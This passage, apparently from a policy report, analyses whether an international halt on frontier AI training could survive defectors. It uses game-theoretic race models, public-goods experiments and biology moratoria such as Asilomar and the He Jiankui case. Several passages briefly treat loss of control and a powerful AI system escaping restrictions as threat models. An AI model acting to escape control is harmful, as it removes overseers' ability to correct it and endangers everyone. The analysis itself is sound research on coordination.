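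When the threshold was known, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups. Everybody could see that 15 was the contribution needed, and 99% of players gave at least that. When the threshold was very uncertain, the average contribution hardly changed, but a few players gave little or nothing, and under the weakest-link rule the others could not make up for them. Under the sum rule, Carlsson and colleagues found no significant effect of uncertainty. That finding is less secure, because in similar experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty cut the success rate under the sum rule from 80% to 7%.

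Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, so a halt belongs in the bottom row of the table. An agreed limit, such as the compute cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, might move it up somewhat by giving everyone a definite number to aim at, though developers could still disagree about whether that number was too loose or too strict. Talking also helped the weakest-link groups. Without the announcements, they reached the known threshold only 30% of the time, and when the threshold was most uncertain, their chance of reaching it was 2%.

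None of these weakest-link games rewarded players for undercutting the group. The players who brought their groups down were confused, cautious or pessimistic about the others, and they usually lost money by it. A halt would be harder to sustain because a defector could gain from breaking it. However, governments and companies can negotiate for months, put agreements in writing and monitor one another, which should make cooperation easier than it was for these students, most of whom could do none of those things.

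### Ten participants at 95%

In the most uncertain weakest-link treatment, 5% of the Viennese students gave nothing, and 40% of the groups were certain to fail because at least one member gave less than the lowest possible threshold. If ten actors each comply independently with probability 0.95, the chance of at least one defector is also about 40%, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. With only two actors, the chance that both comply is 0.95², or about 0.90. For ten actors to match that, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99.

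Lengthening a halt makes a defection more likely, just as adding participants does. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of complying each year, ten actors have only about a one in five chance of getting through three years without a defection.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, and it is probably wrong. Suppose the ten actors are companies, five American and five Chinese, and each government either enforces the halt on all of its companies or releases them all. Then there are only two independent decisions, and the chance of full compliance is back to 0.90. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be 0.95. Correlation can also lower the chance of full compliance. If only one company at a time could get the chips it needed to cheat, no two defections would coincide, and the chance could fall to 0.50.

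Correlated behaviour makes full compliance more likely, but it also makes the failures bigger. Suppose ten actors each have a 0.95 overall chance of complying, but there is a 4% chance of a crisis in which they all resume development, and they decide independently otherwise. The chance that all ten comply is about 0.86, compared with 0.60 if their decisions were always independent. But there is now a 4% chance that all ten race at once, which was practically impossible with independent decisions. Correlation therefore reduces the risk if a single defector is enough to bring about the danger, but increases it if a lone defector is manageable and a general race is not.

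One actor's decision to defect may also cause another's, as when the United States resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union did. Such contagion determines how many actors follow the first defector, but it doesn't affect the chance of a first defection.

### Defectors who mean well

A defector can have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a group in which any member can alone take an action that would affect everyone, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Whoever thinks most highly of the action then decides whether it happens, and in a large group that person has probably overestimated its value. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the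 discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

Suppose that continuing to train AI would be a mistake, and that each of ten developers has a 90% chance of realising this. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one continues, even though all ten want what is best for the world. The dike model leaves out this risk because it assumes that every participant agrees on what a flood is and wants to prevent it.

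Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give some weight to others' decisions to hold back after considering the same question. They might discuss the decision first, or go ahead only if a majority would. Shared evidence would also help AI developers. If they all saw the same test results, their mistakes would be more alike, and the most optimistic developer would be less of an outlier. This works only if the evidence is good, since otherwise they might all make the same mistake.

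The curse would be reversed at the end of a halt. If the agreement let any one participant veto a return to training, the most pessimistic participant would decide when training resumed, and the halt might go on long after it had stopped being useful.

### Which participants count

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett puts goods that states provide by not doing something, such as nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing, in a separate class he calls mutual restraint. They resemble weakest-link goods such as disease eradication, since one country can undo what the others have achieved, but they differ in practice. Smallpox last occurred naturally in Somalia, in 1977, and other countries could send money, vaccine and staff to places that could not eliminate it on their own. With AI, no country can exercise restraint on another's behalf. However, restraint takes no skill or money,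 and a country with no AI industry exercises it without trying.

Mutual restraint does not always follow the weakest-link rule. Radioactive fallout adds up, so the test ban reduced it even though France and China kept testing. Some of the danger from AI may add up too. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. If nine of them stopped, it would fall to 5%. Even if the remaining developer became more careless and its own risk rose to 20%, the halt would still cut the total danger by half.

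How far the weakest-link rule applies to frontier AI depends on why a system would be dangerous. If the chance of an accident varies with each developer's luck and care, stopping nine developers out of ten removes much of the risk. If the methods they all use lead to the same disaster once anyone takes them far enough, one developer is as dangerous as ten. The same is true if the main fear is that somebody will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The single-defector objection to a halt usually assumes one of these last two cases without arguing for it. For a mixture of dangers, a weaker-link rule is probably more accurate, where the least restrained developer matters most but the others still matter somewhat.

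Even under the strict weakest-link rule, only participants able to reach the dangerous level matter. Suppose the danger begins at 80 on the scale used earlier, and a small company could reach 20 at most. If the company ignores the halt completely, the most advanced developer is still whoever it was before, so the company's lack of restraint does no harm.

The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a halt would be. If nearly 200 states joined and each was 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them did would be below one in ten thousand, but most of those states could not train a frontier model even if they wanted to. If only two governments can, and they control their own companies, the chance that both comply is about 90%. If ten companies can act independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%. The remaining countries matter less for what they might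 build than for what they might sell or host, since a state with no AI developers can still rent a data centre to foreign ones.

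## Whether a defector gains by continuing

The objection to a halt assumes that a developer able to continue will want to, as developers do in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. But a race is a prisoner's dilemma only if developers rank the possible outcomes in a particular order, and several recent models of the AI race produce a different one.

### Three games

If two developers can each stop or continue, each faces four possible outcomes. Game theorists write T (temptation) for the value to a developer of continuing while the other stops, R (reward) for both stopping, P (punishment) for both continuing, and S (the sucker's payoff) for stopping alone.

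In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer's best outcome is to continue while the other stops (T), followed by both stopping (R), both continuing (P), and stopping while the other continues (S). Continuing is better whether the other developer stops (T > R) or continues (P > S), so both continue, although both would prefer that both stop.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, R > T > P > S. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Stopping together and continuing together are both equilibria, but both developers are better off stopping together. The weakest-link experiments were many-player versions of this game.

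In chicken, T > R > S > P. The worst outcome is for both developers to continue, so each wants to continue only if the other halts. In the stable outcomes, exactly one developer continues, so the theory predicts a lone defector. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses such games, matches the prisoner's dilemma to capability races, the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices, and chicken to brinkmanship.

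The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on the cost of a catastrophe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. At equal pace each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country's expected payoffs are:

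| Outcome | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates alone (S) | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost c is 1 and an assurance game when c is 3. It changes from one to the other at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. This threshold equals what a country gains, before subtracting the cost, by accelerating while its rival holds back.

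The game of Chicken never arises in this model, because a second accelerating country adds nothing to the cost caused by the first. Abraham and her co-authors list this among the assumptions that later work might change. If the second country added 3 to a cost of 1, the payoff when both accelerate would drop from 5 to 2, below the 3 that a country gets by holding back alone. A country would then do better to keep holding back even if the other defected. So if the dangers of separate AI projects add up, one defection need not bring everyone else back into the race.

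Somebody always builds AGI in the RAND model, whereas nobody would in a successful halt, so holding back in the model is more like a slowdown than a halt. Suppose the present state of the world is worth 0, winning is worth w, and a catastrophe is worth −d. A developer that continues alone causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins. It gains by continuing only if (1 − p)w exceeds pd, so p must be below w/(w + d). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the developer gains nothing by continuing when the risk is 10% or higher.

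This result holds however bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a developer whose rivals have really stopped has nobody to lose to. Fear of losing can still explain why a developer would respond to a defector.

### From cutting corners to pausing

The formal debate goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams of varying skill race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm.

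A disaster becomes more likely as hostility between teams increases and, in most versions of the model, as the number of teams increases. Suppose skill varies over the same range as safety, and every team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the model's formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If all skills are public, the chance with two teams rises to 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

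In this model, every team must build, and a team loses no more in a disaster than the prize is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

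Roussel and his co-authors call the 15% an estimate of the tail risk. In surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the median forecast for extinction itself is often around 5%. The assumption that a pause removes the risk completely has much less support, and it may make pausing look better than it is.

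Two of the four quantities that determine what the states do are the capability gap and technological uncertainty. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. The leader almost always wins when σ is small, but its chance of winning falls toward 50% as σ grows. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

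The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C is the harm each state suffers if control is lost, measured relative to the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.

These quantities produce four "worlds". If the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, both states race when C is below about 1.6 (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise, as in an assurance game. Above 8.9 (Safe Harmony), each pauses even if the other races. These boundaries come from the formulas in the paper's appendix. Letting the loser keep 30% of the prize, or doubling σ, lowers the first boundary to about 0.8, so a mutual pause becomes stable at half the value of C.

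### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The fourth world, Subversion, needs a clear leader. Say the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). With W and σ as before, the model gives these results:

| Choices | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% |
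| Only the laggard races | 0.57 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Only the leader races | 0.54 | −0.27 | 15% |
| Both race | 0.47 | −0.22 | 15% |

The laggard gains by defecting. Racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from one in ten to one in three. It still loses most of the time, and the leader's system is safe, so the laggard takes on only a 5% risk of catastrophe.

If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the leader is much worse off than if both had paused, but it would lose even more by joining the race. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 67% to 90%, but it would also triple the chance of catastrophe. If losing control is this harmful, the leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does. This halt survives its single defector in the sense that the leader still has reason to comply.

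The leader loses 0.33 from the defection and the laggard gains only 0.08, so the leader could compensate the laggard for staying in and still be better off. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would also prevent the defection if the loser could count on 40% of them, because this laggard would then do better to pause.

All this depends on what "pause" means in the model. A leader that has paused still wins two times out of three, so pausing handicaps it but doesn't stop it. In a real halt the leader would stop, and the longer the halt lasted, the more of its lead a defector could make up, which would weaken the leader's reason to hold back. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that their model has only two states, that each chooses only once, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. They expect that adding players would make a halt harder to sustain. They also treat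 each state as a single rational actor, although a government facing an election in a year or two may care more about the election than about the long run.

### How much confidence a halt requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres. They add that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in command could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

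Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer that nobody build such a system, and would race only if they expected others to. The last danger supports this conclusion less well than the first two, because the people who would end up in command may not see it as a danger.

In an assurance game, a state has to estimate how likely it is that its rival has stopped. With the RAND payoffs, once c is above 2, holding back is better if that probability is at least 2/c. The threshold is 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the more dangerous the race is, the less perfect verification needs to be.

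The required confidence also depends on how bad it is to be the only one that stopped. If S in the right-hand column of the RAND table were −20 instead of 1, a state would have to be 96% sure that its rival would stop too. A decisive military advantage for the rival could easily make it that bad, and Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the rival would gain one. In one of their examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it otherwise. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they build it. So the race may well be a problem of trust, as Katzke and Futerman say, but stopping it may require more trust than the two governments have.

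### The argument that no rational actor could pause

Some critics go further and claim that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence may be. Their argument has four premises.

Parties to an arms treaty often comply because they would lose later cooperation if they cheated. A halt to frontier AI development lacks this incentive because the game does not repeat. If one developer reaches a level of AI at which its lead sustains itself, the others have no later round in which to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it.

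This would be a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where only such threats can keep the players cooperating. In an assurance game, nobody gains by defecting from a mutual halt, even if the game is played just once. There can also be time for retaliation in a game that ends. Abraham and her co-authors also analyse a race in rounds, any of which may be the last because AGI might arrive. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with c = 1, and that a country notices its rival's acceleration after one round and then accelerates for good. If AGI arrives within that round, the defector can expect 7 instead of 6. If it arrives later, both countries will be racing and the defector can expect 5. Leaving aside what the countries earn in the meantime, defecting pays only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the other side responds. That could be the case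 if AGI is close or defection takes a long time to detect.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a more general answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Going faster than safety research allows exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can keep to the safe pace by threatening to race if either departs from it. If that threat is credible, it works if and only if staying at the safe pace is worth more to each firm than a race.

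This condition is demanding for profit-seeking firms. When the risk is constant, the yearly rate of disaster in a race has to be at least as high as the extra growth in profits that racing brings. If racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, the firms would keep to the safe pace only if the race carried at least about an 18% chance of disaster every year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that cooperation would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. In their model, a disaster hurts both firms alike, so the result applies less to a race in which the winner might disarm the loser.

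The critics also say that nobody can check compliance, because forbidden work may look like ordinary research until it succeeds, when it is too late to respond. Inspectors probably could not infer a developer's intentions from its experiments, but they can still count chips and look for data centres, and in an assurance game they do not have to be certain. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need construction on a scale that satellites could see, though they add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, might change this. If a small project can be dangerous, the critics' objection has merit.

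The critics next claim that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that it does worse than racing whatever the other side does. They base this claim on minimax regret, a rule for decisions under deep uncertainty. A player using the rule works out the most it could regret each choice once it learns what the others did, then picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret. The critics argue that a state might regret pausing enormously, because it could miss the greatest prize in history, and would regret racing much less.

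A strategy can fail this test without being dominated. In the right-hand column of the RAND table, for example, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses. The rule also does not always favour racing. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a regret of 2 points (P − S), and one that accelerates while its rival holds back has a regret of c − 2 (R − T). Under minimax regret, a country should therefore race when c is 3, as the critics say, but hold back whenever c is above 4. Racing appears safer at every level of danger only if the calculation leaves out what happens when the winner loses control.

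The critics' last premise, that uncertainty favours racing, is their strongest, but it does not always hold. In an assurance game, suspicion can grow until one side defects, because neither can be sure that the other is complying and each knows that the other has the same doubts. Yet the United States suspected secret Soviet nuclear tests for almost three years without resuming its own.

Other kinds of uncertainty make pausing more attractive. In Roussel's model, uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take lowers the threshold at which states are willing to pause, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race. A country that is uncertain about the danger should still act on its average estimate. If it thinks c is equally likely to be 1 or 10, it should act as if c were 5.5, which is well into the range where a mutual halt is stable.

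Together, the premises show that a halt could fail, especially if it starts late and without inspection, but not that every developer gains by leaving it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They also find that slow detection or a rival that never stops can keep the race going.

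### A developer that doubts the danger

So far we have assumed that the players know and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. In practice, each acts on its own estimate, so a race can start even when the actual danger is great enough that stopping is everyone's best choice.

Suppose the true cost in the RAND table is 3, but one country believes it is 1. The doubter thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. Its rival sees an assurance game and would stop if the doubter did, but knows the doubter will accelerate. The rival can get 1 by holding back or 3 by accelerating, so it accelerates too. Each gets 3, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Better verification would not help, because it would only confirm that the doubter is racing. The rival would have to change the doubter's beliefs or incentives.

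When there are many developers, one doubter can defect even if all the others see the halt as an assurance game and trust one another completely. This resembles the unilateralist's curse.

A defector may also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think its own methods are safer than other developers'. If all developers consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, one that puts its own risk at 15% will stop if the others do, and one that puts it at 5% will continue. They could disagree this much after reading the same research. The more confident developer may be right, but if it is wrong, the catastrophe will harm everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats loss of control as a shared harm for this reason, and *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model, contrasts it with a nuclear warhead, which mainly harms the enemy.

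Roussel and his co-authors think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a halt more likely to hold. They point to the 2023 open letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns the public or governments in general. But a halt depends on what the least worried of the few capable developers believes, and on its government. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was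 falling behind a rival.

Misjudging a rival's plans can do as much harm as misjudging the technology. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in Chinese officials' public statements or actions that clearly shows an attempt to get there first. But in an assurance game, each side races if it expects the other to. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel forced to start racing if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

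## The recombinant DNA moratorium and later halts in biology research

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. No treaty or inspectors enforced the request. A likely explanation is that a laboratory that carried on alone would have gained very little. Biologists have since tried to hold back from other work, sometimes when there was more to gain from continuing, and their record is some evidence of how much a defector's gain matters in practice.

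### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could cut out a gene with enzymes, splice it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) and grow it in *E. coli*. Some of them were worried because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

Paul Berg of Stanford University had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, he was "really shocked" that some of the scientists who wrote in for plasmids two years later were planning the same kind of experiment.

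The National Academy of Sciences then appointed Berg to head a committee, which published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in the journal Science. Berg and his co-signers asked everyone to defer two kinds of experiment. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For splicing in other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers consider the experiments carefully first. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

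The halt was narrow enough that most recombinant DNA research could continue, and the meeting set a date by which people would at least reconsider it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to develop the technique, both signed, so the people best placed to get ahead of other researchers were among those who offered to wait.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was checking, so this can only mean that no breach has come to light. That is still fairly good evidence of compliance, because academic biologists gain little from an experiment they have to keep secret.

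### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, and at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out.

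The agreement was possible partly because researchers could breed weakened bacteria and plasmids that would hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The participants thought these could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" and promised to share them freely. Experiments with tumour viruses could resume in weakened hosts and a moderately secure laboratory. The participants continued to defer a few kinds of work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

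The meeting was less orderly than its statement suggests. The historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the scientists did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

In June 1976 the NIH issued rules that replaced the voluntary restraint. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. The rules prohibited some experiments and required others to use plasmids and bacteria that the NIH had certified as safe enough. They did not bind private companies, though many said they would comply. As evidence accumulated that the work was less dangerous than people had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

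### Insulin and the price of waiting

A laboratory that defected in the autumn of 1974 might have published a paper a few months before its rivals. But it would have needed plasmids or enzymes that only a few laboratories could supply, and a journal willing to print an experiment that some of the field's most prominent scientists had asked others not to do. It would also have angered the agency that funded its research. In terms of the games above, continuing alone was worth little more than stopping together, and quite possibly less.

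Recombinant DNA research already had commercial potential during the moratorium. In November 1974, Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which eventually earned more than $200 million. But Cohen and Boyer had already published the method, and nobody had to do a deferred experiment to profit from it.

By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which promised scientific fame and a large pharmaceutical market. At the University of California, San Francisco, the postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene using pBR322, a plasmid that NIH advisers had recommended for approval but the NIH director had not yet certified. The researchers reportedly learned at a meeting on 4 February that the certification was missing. On 19 March, after his department's chairman, William Rutter, had spoken to a senior NIH official,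 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again in a different plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April even though it was less safe than the first. Rutter and a colleague announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the earlier attempt.

The journal Science made the story public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard and that the researchers said they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error. That claim is hard to reconcile with the six-week gap. A Senate subcommittee held hearings and asked why UCSF's own safety committee had been told so late. The researchers were embarrassed but suffered no serious penalty.

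Confusion probably contributed as much to the breach as greed did, and Ullrich needed only weeks to start again. The silence afterwards looks more like the effect of competition. Even so, other laboratories did not start ignoring the rules. In 1978 a rival team from Harvard went to Porton Down, a former British biological weapons laboratory, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the work required stricter containment than the team had at home. Because of contamination, the team ended up with rat insulin instead. That year a new company, Genentech, got bacteria to make human insulin from genes its collaborators had built chemically. The NIH rules hardly restricted the use of such genes.

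The NIH could punish researchers when it wanted to. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost his post as a division head and part of his federal funding.

### He Jiankui

A halt on gene editing in human embryos intended for pregnancy had much weaker backing. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Many countries had laws against such editing, but China had guidelines with few penalties.

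He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. They did not need the treatment because fertility clinics can already keep a father's HIV from reaching his child. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and may not have reached all of the girls' cells.

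Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plan. In April 2018 he told one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, about the pregnancy. Mello objected in private, but none of them told the public. On 25 November the journalist Antonio Regalado, who had found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials, broke the story in MIT Technology Review. He Jiankui had been preparing his own publicity and quickly released videos announcing the births. Three days later he defended the work before a shocked audience at the next summit, in Hong Kong.

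His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics papers and practised medicine illegally in pursuit of fame and profit. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. By then a third edited child had been born. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

One defector, He Jiankui, was enough to bring about the births of gene-edited children that the norm was meant to prevent. But few others wanted to follow him. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he planned to implant edited embryos, but he never obtained permission and is not known to have done it. No further births have been confirmed. He Jiankui's work put no other laboratory at a disadvantage, and anyone tempted to copy him could see that he had been punished. The restraint may not last, because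 some American start-ups have raised money since 2025 to make embryo editing safe.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent halt concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Proteins, DNA and many other biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms and might escape immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria.

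In 2019 this seemed an attractive project. Ornes describes a workshop in Virginia where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist among them, recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund it. The foundation awarded $4 million that year, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), and Chinese and European agencies supported related work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew worried, and in 2022 he went to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists, who could not reassure him either.

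In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists published a warning about mirror life in Science, along with a 299-page technical report. They asked funders not to support research towards creating it and asked scientists to pause such work, as AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reported. Several of them had earlier hoped to make mirror bacteria, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute. As in 1974, some of the people most likely to defect were asking for the halt. Members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped.

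The halt is still informal. Ireland reports that by early 2026 several American funders had refused to pay for such work and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had imposed one. Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct. In February 2026, NTI, an American security organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly reaffirmed "the shared view that such organisms should never be created" (NTI, 2026). In November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in 10 to 30 years.

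Almost nobody objects to giving up mirror bacteria, but researchers disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant and now warns against mirror life, would not build one because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, wants to use it to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Zhu (2025) argues that a moratorium on basic research would be premature. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components. He proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary cell from its parts, which he thinks would still leave time to regulate before a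 mirror cell became possible.

Some scientists doubt the danger as well as the timetable. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that a mirror bacterium would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He may be right, but if he is wrong, a capable laboratory that came to share his view would be the confident doubter described in the previous section.

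The halt has required little sacrifice so far, since none of its participants could have made a mirror bacterium this decade anyway. If the warning is correct, whoever made one would also be exposed to it, so a rational laboratory has hardly any reason to defect, though a state seeking a weapon might see it differently. The halt will be tested when the technology is close. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that a participant at a meeting in Geneva asked how the rest of the world could hold perhaps a dozen capable states to account. Two of the panellists pointed to the treaty protecting the ozone layer, whose broad benefits, in their view, did much to keep countries complying.

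### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want to halt AI often cite these cases. The 2023 open letter gave human cloning and heritable gene editing as examples of technologies that society had already paused. The comparison has some merit because frontier AI, like recombinant DNA in 1974, is developed by a small number of groups who know one another's work, and they depend on a few suppliers.

The biologists also acted before anyone had been hurt. Ornes questions whether the older cases hold lessons for mirror life, arguing that they arose from the demonstrated risks of existing technologies. The recombinant DNA technique did exist, but the Berg letter describes the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". People who worry about superintelligence base their concern on potential risk too.

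Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. He pointed out in Nature in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists had since gone to work for companies. AI developers are even more commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI do not depend on a public agency's grants, and they can sell a model without publishing a paper about it. A biologist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment eventually had to reveal it, as He Jiankui did, but an AI company could profit from using a forbidden model internally.

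A halt to frontier training would also demand more of its participants than the recombinant DNA moratorium did. Berg's colleagues gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months and had plenty of other work to do, while AI companies that joined a halt would have to stop their main business, perhaps for years. If one company went ahead anyway, its rivals would have a commercial reason to resume, which no biologist had after He Jiankui's announcement.

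The moratorium was also easier to end. The scientists at Asilomar could resume most experiments at lower risk by using weakened bacteria, and they could adjust the precautions as they learned more. AI developers can restrict a model's access to the outside world, but they have no comparably reliable way to make a powerful system harmless if it escapes. Zhu's proposal to wait for a technical milestone before regulating would also be risky for AI, because it depends on a long interval between the warning and the danger. With AI systems already doing part of the research, that interval could be short.

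## Companies that will stop only if their rivals stop

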